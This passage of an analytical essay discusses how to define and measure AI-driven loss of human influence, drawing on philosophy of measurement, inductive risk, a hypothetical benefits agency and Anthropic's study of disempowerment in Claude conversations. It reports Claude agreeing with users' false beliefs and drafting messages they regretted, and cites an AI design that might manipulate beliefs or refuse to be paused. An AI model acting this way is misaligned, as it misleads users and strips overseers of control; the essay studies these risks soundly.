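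Alexandrova also thinks that researchers learn about values by learning facts. Psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. Similarly, someone who has watched many engineers work without AI may have a better idea of which lost skills cause trouble. She would keep some claims mixed so that science can use this knowledge.

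Peters (2020) disputes nearly all of this in *Values in science*. He argues that researchers could use the majority's definition, or one that nobody has studied yet, without endorsing it. If philosophers or elected officials chose the definitions, they could still draw on the researchers' knowledge by asking them for advice. Peters also doubts that mixed claims are special. Defining well-being as life satisfaction directs attention to one phenomenon instead of another, which agenda-setting values do anyway. He adds that we could regard defining terms as a step before science begins, so the research that follows might still be free of values.

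They also disagree about two dangers that Alexandrova identifies. *Inattention* is failing to notice the value judgment in a measure. She recalls a British Treasury economist who exclaimed that "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" *Imposition* is building in a view that the people under study have good reason to reject. Peters replies that Nagel's conditionals already guard against both, because they state the definition explicitly and don't present it as the best one.

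Peters seems right that a careful journal article loses little by stating its claims conditionally. But other people can easily drop the "if" when they repeat the finding. One newspaper changed Anthropic's "leads" to "directing", and "dependent by a 30% criterion" would probably be repeated no more accurately. A conditional claim can also impose a definition in practice if nobody studies any other. Peters answers that this might be a moral failing but not a failure of objectivity. That is a fair point about the word "objectivity", but it wouldn't help an engineer whose employer uses the score to decide her promotion.

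Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims can still be objective if people have properly examined the values in them. She recommends that researchers state their value assumptions, check whether the finding holds under rival definitions and, if it doesn't, consult the people concerned. Checking rival definitions can prevent a lot of argument. If engineers can't keep a hospital's computers running without AI, they are dependent by almost any definition. But some findings change with the definition. Alexandrova cites a study which found that higher income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so the choice of measure can determine whether economic growth appears to promote well-being.

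### Who should define "dependence"?

Alexandrova and Fabian describe three options for researchers who need to measure something thick.

Researchers can treat a word such as "dependence" as a technical term and ignore its evaluative meaning. Physicists did something like this with "mass", and Newton's concept proved so useful that it hardly matters whether it matches what people ordinarily meant. A laboratory could define "dependence" as a slowdown of 30% or more, but politicians and employers will still understand the word in its ordinary sense. Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers have a responsibility to foresee such misuse, and also to study what matters to the public. They accept purely technical definitions for theoretical work far from any application.

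Researchers can instead make the value judgment themselves and defend it openly. Some economists, for example, argue that life satisfaction is a democratic measure because it lets people judge their lives by whatever they consider important. But they did not ask people whether they agreed with the measure. Alexandrova and Fabian warn that this option can lead to coercion. They mention British research that identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. That recommendation could lead the state to make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. An AI company that defined "overreliance" on its own product would also have an obvious conflict of interest. This option is safer when a finding holds under every plausible definition.

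The third option is to settle the definition through a legitimate political process that includes the people the research will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian prefer this option for research close to policy. They recommend *coproduction*, in which members of the public, service providers and scholars share power over how to define and measure the concept.

They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its work helped people in financial hardship to "thrive". Some existing questionnaires were too long for a person desperately seeking money, and answers to general questions about well-being did not change enough in response to the charity's help. The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter that asked people what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about those in their circumstances. It drew 1,550 responses.

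A working group then brought together equal numbers of people who had experienced financial insecurity, staff of the charity, and academics. Its members interviewed one another. The academics looked for common themes in the 23 interviews and brought those themes to the group for debate. Twelve more people with experience of hardship reviewed the draft at a workshop. The charity's service users contributed throughout and received pay equivalent to the London living wage.

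The group agreed on a theory of thriving, which shows that coproduction is possible. When Alexandrova and Fabian published, however, the group had only possible questionnaire items and no fully validated scale. The workshop participants mostly suggested changes to the wording, perhaps because the theory was sound, or perhaps because people are reluctant to challenge a nearly finished draft. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge that participation can become a box-ticking exercise or a form of public relations, and that it may lead to technically weaker measures. They reply that experts in measurement also make debatable choices, such as dropping a question because of its statistical properties even though patients consider it crucial.

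A software company could probably coproduce a definition of dependence with its engineers, who would know which skills they would miss. Coproducing one for a whole country would be much harder, and Alexandrova and Fabian concede that coproduction may not suit national statistics. International comparisons also create pressure to leave the values vague. According to *Between Thickness and Comparability*, a conference abstract, the World Happiness Report makes countries comparable by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, which leaves open what each person means by a good life.

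### When a fair vote picks the indicator

Even a perfectly democratic choice of definition may leave some people at a disadvantage. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, illustrates this with a family choosing a holiday. The parents give their children a dossier about possible destinations. One child cares only about water, but her brothers care about ice cream, and they outvote her on what the family's priorities should be. If the dossier then covers only ice cream, she can't tell which places have a beach or propose a compromise that would suit everyone. She can reasonably complain about the dossier even though she lost the vote fairly.

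Thoma calls this problem *epistemic inequality*, and her real-world example is inflation. Britain's main consumer price index weights households by their spending, so it reflects richer households more. Anti-poverty campaigners complain that it misses much of what the poorest buy, such as supermarket own-brand products. People who share the values built into the index can support their arguments with official statistics, while the campaigners have to rely on anecdotes.

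Thoma treats what a society decides to pursue and what it measures as separate questions. She wants official bodies to publish several indicators, or to let people change the weights within one, so that the losing side can still make its case and hold the government to account. She accepts that Turn2us might reach a real consensus on "thriving" for its own purposes, but thinks such a consensus is unrealistic for the highly aggregated measures that guide national policy.

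Suppose a government consulted widely, defined AI dependence as slower work without AI, and collected no data on who makes decisions. Citizens who cared more about human influence would have only anecdotes to support their view, even if they were right. Thoma's solution has drawbacks, since measurement is expensive and a longer list of indicators makes it easier to pick the flattering ones. But these drawbacks seem smaller when people disagree about whether a rise in an indicator is good or bad, as they often do with AI.

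### Testing a mixed claim impartially

People with different values may still be able to agree on how common dependence is, even if values help to define it. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) argues that defining a concept is different from finding out where it applies. Its example is *hypersegregation*, a term that the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton introduced in 1989 for extreme racial segregation in American cities.

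"Segregation" had long been ambiguous. In the 1920s one researcher drew two maps of each city, one marking the areas where Black residents were a majority and the other with a dot for every 100 Black residents. Massey and Denton compared 20 statistical indices of segregation and found that they measured five different patterns. One of these is unevenness, for which they preferred the dissimilarity index:

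D = ½ × Σ |*xᵢ*/*X* − *yᵢ*/*Y*|

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the numbers of minority and white residents in neighbourhood *i*, *X* and *Y* are their citywide totals, and Σ means adding up over all neighbourhoods. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and one contains 80% of the city's minority residents and 20% of its white residents. D is then ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6, so 60% of the minority residents would have to move for both neighbourhoods to have the same mix as the city.

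A minority is hypersegregated in a city if it scores at least 0.6 on four or more of the five patterns. Values helped shape this definition. For example, Massey and Denton counted living near the city centre as a form of segregation partly because minorities there had the oldest and worst housing. They also thought several patterns together did more harm than each would alone.

Once they had fixed the definition, however, anyone could check who met it. Two other researchers applied it to four minorities using the 2000 census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asian and Native American residents in none. Someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would get the same numbers from the same calculation. Likewise, people who disagree about whether dependence on AI is bad could time the same engineers and agree on how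 many meet a 30% criterion.

Alexandrova agrees that values should play no further part in accepting a hypothesis once people have chosen the measures, the methods and the required strength of evidence. But she points out that a definition limits what a study can find. A survey that defined dependence as *feeling* unable to cope without AI could never identify dependent engineers who wrongly believe they could cope.

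Risjord and colleagues also argue that the values in a thick term should not influence the choice of indicator, because those values make no difference if they favour the most reliable indicator and do harm if they favour a worse one. This argument is convincing when one indicator is clearly more reliable. But suppose one quick test for dependence misses 5% of dependent engineers and wrongly flags 30% of the others, while a second test misses 30% and wrongly flags 5%. If half the engineers are dependent, the two tests make the same number of mistakes, so choosing between them requires a judgment about which mistake is worse.

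### How sure to be before warning

The same question arises when an observer decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a warning. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas more recently, that how much evidence we should require depends on how bad the consequences of being wrong would be. In Alexandrova's example, relatively little evidence can be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because the side effect is so serious. Inductive risk affects neutral claims as much as mixed ones, since "the engineers became 40% slower" could also be wrong.

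A short calculation shows how the costs determine a warning level. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the danger is real. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_missed the cost of missing a real danger. An observer who warns is wrong only if there is no danger, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If she stays silent, her expected cost is *p* × C_missed. She should warn when silence has the higher expected cost:

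*p* × C_missed > (1 − *p*) × C_false

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Warn when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 75% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 25% |
| Nine times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

Two people with the same data and the same probability can therefore disagree rationally about whether to warn. Suppose both began with a 10% probability that a company's use of AI was going badly, and both moved to 28% when its reviewers caught fewer planted errors. A safety officer who thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm should warn at any probability above 10%, and so should warn now. A finance director who thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad should warn only if the probability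 rises above 50%. More discussion of the planted errors won't settle their disagreement unless it moves the probability below 10% or above 50%.

They can still argue about the costs, and one of them may be mistaken. The finance director might have counted the company's losses but left out its customers', or the safety officer might have assumed that a warning would prevent all the damage. In the formula, C_missed should include only the harm that a warning would avert, minus the cost of responding to it. If a missed danger would cost nine times as much as a false alarm, but a warning could prevent only a third of that, the right ratio is three to one and the safety officer's warning level rises to 25%.

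False alarms can also become more harmful as they accumulate. If an observer warns whenever the probability reaches 10%, and her probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten warnings she gives at exactly 10% will be false. Her colleagues may stop listening, and she should include that harm in C_false.

The formula is less helpful when someone thinks a missed danger would be almost infinitely bad. If it were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the warning level would be about one in a million, and almost any reading would justify a warning. Setting a separate level for each response then makes more sense. A low probability can justify an email to team leaders, because the email does little harm if the danger turns out not to exist. Suspending all use of AI is much more disruptive and needs a higher probability, unless it would also prevent much more harm.

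Publishing the probability behind a warning is a good idea, because readers could otherwise mistake a warning given at 15% for a claim that things are probably going badly. But reporting only the probability and letting others decide what to do would not remove these value judgments altogether. Before arriving at 15%, the observer may have had to decide whether to discard a week when the reviewers were short-staffed, and that decision could also lead to a false alarm or a missed danger.

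Observers who issue warnings should also publish how bad they assumed a false alarm and a missed danger to be. If they don't, a reader can work out the ratio between the two from the warning level. A company that acts only when it is more than 80% sure of danger is treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed danger, and its engineers or customers may want to dispute that.

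## The same readings under different standards of a good transition

When people accept the same facts about a reading, much of their remaining disagreement comes from applying different value standards: welfare, human influence, fair distribution and resilience.

*Welfare* is how well people's lives go. Classical utilitarians take it to be pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, and they judge everything by its total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains that they can value liberty or an equal share of power only as a means to welfare. If an arrangement makes people better off, utilitarians do not care who makes the decisions.

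*Human influence* is whether people shape the institutions that govern them. The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, calls being kept out of political life "a major deprivation". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes influence as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have this influence without doing every task themselves, and Bales points out that evidence of AI gaining power does not by itself show that humans have lost it.

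*Fair distribution* is about who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Egalitarians hold that everyone's interests should advance equally, or at least that everyone should have an equal opportunity to advance them. Sen notes that a 10% drop in national income, which may look small after decades of rapid growth, can ruin millions of lives if it falls on those least able to bear it. The standard can also apply to power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI system with the objective of increasing human power and distributing it fairly among people and over time.

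*Resilience* means that essential functions survive a failure. Engineers judge a power grid partly by what happens when a station breaks down, and Sen judges states in a similar way. In many respects China was doing much better economically than India, but nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, while the government did not correct its faulty policies for three years. He warns that insecurity can lurk "behind what looks like a healthy state".

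### One benefits agency, four verdicts

Suppose a government agency lets AI decide 60% of claims for benefits. (The agency's figures are illustrative.) Wrong decisions fall from 8% of claims to 4%, and waiting times halve. Successful appeals become rarer. The share of staff who could decide a claim unaided falls from 90% to 30%. Everyone accepts that AI caused these changes.

This looks like a success by the welfare standard. The agency gets 40 fewer decisions wrong in every 1,000, and claimants hear sooner, which matters a great deal to somebody who can't pay the rent. But an error rate counts all mistakes equally. If the staff's mistakes were mostly underpayments of a few pounds and the AI system's leave people with no income, half as many errors could do more harm.

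Someone who cares about influence would probably start with the appeals. Suppose every error is a wrongful refusal. Before AI, the agency wrongly refused 80 claimants in 1,000, and 20 of them won on appeal. It now wrongly refuses 40. If 10 of those win, appeals work as well as before, and fewer succeed only because there are fewer errors. If just 4 win, a wrongly refused claimant's chance of winning an appeal has fallen from 25% to 10%, perhaps because nobody at the agency can explain the decision to her. Even then, the number of people left with a wrongful refusal falls from 60 to 36, so the same figures can show both a gain in welfare and a loss of influence.

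The overall error rate also doesn't show which claimants the errors affect. Suppose that a tenth of claimants have irregular work or unusual illnesses, and that staff used to get 8% of decisions wrong both for them and for everyone else. If the agency now gets 2% of ordinary cases wrong and 22% of unusual ones, it makes 18 + 22 = 40 errors in 1,000 claims. It reports an error rate of 4%, half the old rate, even though the rate for unusual cases has nearly tripled.

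Resilience depends on what happens when the AI system fails. Suppose the agency receives 1,800 claims a week and has 200 caseworkers, each of whom can decide ten claims a week if they know how to work without AI. In the past, 180 of them knew how, so the agency could keep up during a failure. Now only 60 do, so a four-week failure would leave 4,800 people waiting for a decision.

| Standard | Verdict on the reported figures | Further fact needed |
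|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Good, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful | How much harm each error does |
| Human influence | Undecided | Whether wrongly refused claimants can still win appeals, and who can change the system's rules |
| Fair distribution | Undecided | Errors and waiting times for each group of claimants |
| Resilience | Bad, unless there is a working backup | How many claims the agency could decide during a failure |

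The agency could collect every fact in the last column and the verdicts might still conflict. The conflict would be sharper if the whole state worked like this agency.

### The efficient state

Kulveit and colleagues describe such a state, in which AI makes the government more efficient, crime falls and public services improve, while citizens have less and less say in what the government does. Most of the statistics people usually use to judge governments would get better as this happened.

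In its summary of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours remarks that some apparent "disempowerment" could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems expertly manage and fundamentally control. The quotation marks are sensible, since the word normally implies that something has gone wrong. Humanity might even decide one day to leave the future to AI systems that it considered worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours worries about a handover that nobody intended and few people would endorse, such as one in which AI systems with no conscious experience gradually replace us.

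Whether the citizens of the efficient state have lost anything depends on why influence is valuable.

### Influence as valuable in itself

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, offers probably the best argument that influence matters even when life is good. Republicans define freedom as not living under anyone's arbitrary power. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of this idea to a superintelligent AI that treats people well. Under Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. Domination can therefore exist without any interference, as when a kind owner lets a dog roam the house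 but could confine it at any time.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for our own good. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it effectively and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. Even with a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, we would still depend on what it wanted, so Sparrow thinks it would have to be unable to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

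This argument applies less directly to the benefits agency, because its officials could switch the software off. Claimants who have no effective way to contest a decision might still be under the arbitrary power of those officials or of the software's supplier. But a clerk who could refuse a claim on a whim, with no appeal, also dominated claimants. On Pettit's account, the chance of overturning a wrong decision matters more than the 60% figure.

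*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* gives a different reason. It accepts that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, fail when the ruler is an AI. But it argues that a people under such a ruler would lack adequate opportunity for moral achievement of its own. When a country's citizens abolish a cruel benefits rule after years of argument, they achieve something together that they would not have achieved if an AI system had quietly corrected the rule.

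Most citizens already have very little individual control, which is a problem for arguments from self-government. If freedom meant choosing the rules that bind us, everyone who lost a vote would be unfree. Pettit's version seems less vulnerable to this objection because it requires only that people can contest decisions.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes further and argues that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy, even if AI acts in our best interests. This is hard to believe about small choices, which people often give up for convenience without regret. It is more plausible in the case that most concerns Krook, where AI places humanity under something like a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for a person who cannot.

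### Influence as protection

On the rival view, votes, appeals and protests are valuable only because they stop powerful people from neglecting or abusing everyone else. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that only protecting people's interests or rights can justify having power over them. If he is right, we should judge any distribution of political power by the quality of the decisions it produces.

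Some evidence suggests that influence does protect people. After Black Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state than before. Sen observes that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, defends democratic institutions as the least dangerous ones available, because a single class, group or individual is least likely to capture them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that when people can't understand a government's decisions, this opacity undermines legitimacy only through the violations of the public's rights that result. It adds that algorithms don't seem to be bound by such rights and obligations the way human officials are, so the argument may not apply to rule by AI.

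*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, draws the optimistic conclusion. It argues that what matters is whether decisions are good for people or match what they would have wanted. Because humans are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, it says, refusing to hand control to AI systems that really shared our aims could be "a grave mistake". The notes are much less optimistic about AI systems that only partly share our aims.

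Suppose that services in the efficient state stay good. If citizens' influence matters in itself, they have already lost something, and the better services at most compensate them for it. If it matters only as protection, they have lost nothing yet, but they may be less safe. Sen writes that people may hardly miss democracy's protective power while everything is going smoothly, so their satisfaction in good years is weak evidence that they could do without it.

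An illustrative calculation shows how weak. Suppose that in a normal year people's welfare is 70 points in a responsive state and 80 in the efficient one. In both, a disastrous policy begins with probability *p* each year and costs 100 points a year until the government corrects it. The responsive state takes one year to do so, and the efficient state takes three. Average welfare per year is then

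responsive state: 70 − 100*p*

efficient state: 80 − 300*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 5%. At 2% the efficient state leads 74 to 68, and at 8% it trails 56 to 62. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82% if *p* is 2% and about 43% if it is 8%. So a decade of excellent services would be less than twice as likely when giving up influence was wise (2%) as when it was a serious error (8%).

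Someone who holds the protective view should also accept any substitute that protects people equally well, such as a reliable way of detecting and reversing bad policies without votes, but someone who values influence in itself should not. Estlund asks how robust the requirement of democracy would be if the alternatives performed profoundly better. Evidence about safeguards can't settle that question for someone who thinks performance isn't all that matters.

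### Whose values, if AI changes them?

Asking citizens whether they like the efficient state may not settle whether the transition was good, because AI may have changed what they value. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this could happen. Competition rewards people who hand more control to AI, and they adopt beliefs that make sense of what they are already doing. They stop caring about what happens in twenty years and come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own aims. They also choose AI systems that play down what humanity is losing, so public approval would rise as the losses grew.

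Values can also change for good reasons, so a change in values doesn't prove manipulation. The Indian state of Kerala reduced its fertility rate to 1.7 children per woman without coercion, and Sen gives much of the credit to public discussion, including of how large families affect young women's lives. He argues that we can't take preferences as given without asking whether people were free to discuss them.

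*Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered to the extent that, among other things, their value judgments don't reflect their own values. For privacy reasons, the study could analyse only single conversations, and users may approve of a conversation even when it disempowers them. A person's judgment could match her values on the day of the conversation even if AI had changed those values over the previous year.

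Suppose that most people in 2026 think an official should decide whether someone gets benefits, and that by 2046, after living with AI for twenty years, most see no point in having an official decide. An observer could judge the change in three ways.

If we judge the transition by the values of 2026, AI systems cannot improve the verdict by persuading people. But earlier values may be prejudiced or ignorant. Sen recalls meeting a woman who was president of Switzerland, where women had been unable to vote only a quarter of a century before. By the values of many earlier Swiss voters, her career would have been a sign of decline.

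Judging the transition by the values of 2046 respects the people who have to live with the result, but it would endorse any arrangement that made people approve of it. Krook recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His reply shows that outsiders can badly misjudge whether people are content. Krook adds that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy, but this doesn't address the harder case, in which someone is really content, but only because the arrangement has shaped her.

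The third option is to judge by what people would endorse on informed reflection, if they knew the relevant facts, including how AI had influenced them, and had time to think and argue freely. Such reflection involves what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or what we want to want. A claimant in 2046 might find that she likes leaving decisions to AI but wishes she didn't. But nobody can observe what everyone would conclude under these conditions. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how much reflection is enough. People may also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they hear first, and an AI system that supplied the facts could steer the outcome.

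Informed reflection seems the best of the three because it accounts for both moral progress and manipulation. Researchers could approximate it by briefing a random sample of citizens from independent sources, letting them debate, and checking whether they still approved. This would work only where people could still get independent information and argue openly. Even an observer who cares only about welfare therefore has a reason to preserve some human influence, since without it she would struggle to learn what people's welfare consists of.

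Telling an AI system to increase people's power instead of their satisfaction would not remove the problem either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a system with this objective might strategically manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

### Where the standards agree

Some sets of readings lead to the same judgment under all four standards. The change at the benefits agency would fail all four if the agency made more errors, took longer, stopped correcting its mistakes on appeal and could no longer work without AI. It would meet all four if errors and waiting times fell for every group, claimants could contest decisions as easily as before and staff could still take over from the AI. Even then, someone who believes that only a human should decide another person's income might still object.

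The agency's actual results fall between these cases. Most of them cause little disagreement individually. Hardly anyone objects to fewer errors or shorter waits, and nobody welcomes the fall in the number of staff who can decide a claim, although a utilitarian may not mind it if the system never fails. Disagreement starts when people add up the gains and losses, because they weigh them differently. People would disagree about the 60% figure even on its own, since some would count it as a loss and others would not count it at all.

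An observer could give verdicts only where every reasonable standard agrees. This resembles John Rawls's idea that political society should be regulated by principles that are the subject of an *overlapping consensus*, meaning that people can accept them from different moral starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Thomas Christiano's objection that people who may appeal only to what others accept must live in a society that falls short of their own standards. He finds it unclear why this is less of an imposition than living under principles one rejects. Likewise, if the agency published verdicts only on errors and waiting times, because everyone agrees about those, it would leave out what defenders of influence care about most.

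The agency could sometimes reduce the disagreement by changing how it uses AI. Suppose staff decided a random tenth of claims without AI and made errors in 8% of them, while the error rate for the rest stayed at 4%. The overall rate would be 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%, only slightly worse than now. If this kept most caseworkers able to do the job without AI, it would answer much of the objection from resilience. Claimants in that tenth would face twice the risk of a wrong decision, but random selection would at least give everyone the same chance of being chosen.

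## Measures that try to separate help from loss of influence

Some researchers have tried to measure loss of influence directly, instead of inferring it from how much people use AI. One group examined conversations for signs that a chatbot was replacing people's own judgment. Another built a mathematical model of who can decide what in a group that includes AI systems. David Krueger has suggested several simpler tests, such as checking whether human reviewers notice planted errors.

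### What counts as disempowerment in a conversation

*Who's in Charge?* studies about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the study, and two of his three colleagues had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines disempowerment much more narrowly than that paper does. A person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not match her values.

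The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI system could disempower her in three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** It tells her that the area is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- **Value judgment distortion:** She has the facts right, but it pressures her into ranking economic needs above a forest that matters more to her.
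- **Action distortion:** She knows the facts and her own mind, but she is short of time and asks the AI to write her public comment. The comment she sends does not express her view.

Losing a skill is not on this list because the researchers count it as disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver can still find out where she is and go where she wants, so they do not consider her less empowered. She may still depend on GPS, and anyone who cares about resilience could object that satellites can fail.

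The researchers treat deference similarly. Children appropriately defer to their parents, and some adults willingly enter relationships where they give up authority. The researchers count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the person's values. By this definition, a man who doesn't care where he goes on holiday could let an AI choose for twenty years without being disempowered.

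The study's value standard is therefore authenticity and an accurate view of the world. This differs from welfare, because a comforting false belief counts as disempowering even if it makes someone happier. It also differs from influence over institutions, because a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his situation and acts by his own values. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment, so a low rate of the latter in these conversations would not show that people still had a say in their economy or government.

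The measure is based mainly on authenticity, but it also reflects a judgment about harm. The researchers excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent because they think an AI system should not empower people to do harm.

### Potential harm and actual harm

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to visiting a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients believe about their health. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts as her patients would want.

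The researchers say deference need not be harmful, but their measure of potential includes harmless deference, so the rates are easy to misread. For example, if a man regularly asks Claude whether he has treated his sister fairly, the conversation can count towards value judgment distortion potential even if he would have reached the same conclusion by himself.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, about one for every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%, about one for every fifty. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later told it things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual value judgment distortion, but they think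 all these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes such signs as reasonable evidence that people acted on the conversations, but not confirmation.

### How Claude rated the conversations

AI models read the transcripts to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining transcript as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each form of distortion. Asking "should I send this now?" might count as mild action distortion, while handing over decisions in many areas of life would count as severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating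 the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

To check these ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 comparisons and were within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a loose test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe".

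A sample of 50 conversations is also too small to show how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. Severe ratings are so rare that even a low error rate matters. Of the 110,000 conversations it rated, Opus gave about 1,140 a severe rating for reality distortion. If it did so by mistake in one in 200 of the 110,000, nearly half of those 1,140 ratings would be errors. In a separate test, the screening model also missed cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some form of distortion. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

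### How common the patterns were

The table gives Anthropic's approximate rates for all conversations.

| Form of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All three severe rates are below one in a thousand. Action distortion is the most common form at the moderate level but the rarest at the severe level. A newspaper could therefore report that Claude mainly takes over people's decisions or that it mainly threatens their understanding of reality, depending on whether it used the moderate or the severe rates.

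A low rate can still affect many people. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and behaved as Claude did, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion.

Opus rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, but fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use Claude for. It would fall if many more programmers signed up, even if nothing changed for people asking about their relationships.

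In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude seldom invented facts; more often it enthusiastically agreed with what users already believed, such as that the authorities were watching them or that they were prophets. Users also asked for moral verdicts on their partners and for messages they could send word for word. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for this kind of help and usually accepted it.

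The rates apply to one company's consumer product and mostly to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accounted for about 62% of use that week. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different people, and newer models may have different rates.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, increasing sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

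People began to talk to Claude about riskier subjects, but this cannot explain the whole increase, because the share also rose *within* the riskiest subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the time of the sharp increase, but the rise was spread over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden change. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, has declined with each generation of its models, which makes it less likely that growing sycophancy caused the rise.

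The users may have changed instead. Opus detected many more signs of vulnerability as the year went on. The researchers doubt that people's lives were steadily getting worse, but users might have become more comfortable talking about their problems, or more vulnerable people might have started leaving ratings.

The rise could even come from Claude getting better at ordinary tasks. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 300 complaints about basic failures and 20 conversations (2%) with moderate or severe potential. A year later, a better model produces only 100 such complaints and nothing else changes, so the 20 conversations are now 2.5% of 800. The researchers could not separate these explanations and think several probably contributed. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it does not show that Claude became more disempowering.

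### Why approval is a poor guide

For each of the three forms of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it was not just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. Approval was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not their own.

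The fall in approval is weak evidence that people like these conversations until they find out what happens when they follow the advice, though this may be true. Opus often identified actual harm from expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The researchers also never found a confirmed example of actual value judgment distortion on which to check the ratings, so that part of the result is especially uncertain.

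The exception, which is more worrying, is that people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave above-average ratings. Most of them continued to express those beliefs, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

Satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether people are keeping their own judgment. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 80% of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential and to 75% of the others (illustrative figures). A thumbs up then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, in favour of the conversation being one of the others, which makes it very weak evidence that the conversation had moderate or severe potential. Someone who judged AI only by how people feel at the time could still count the rating as a success.

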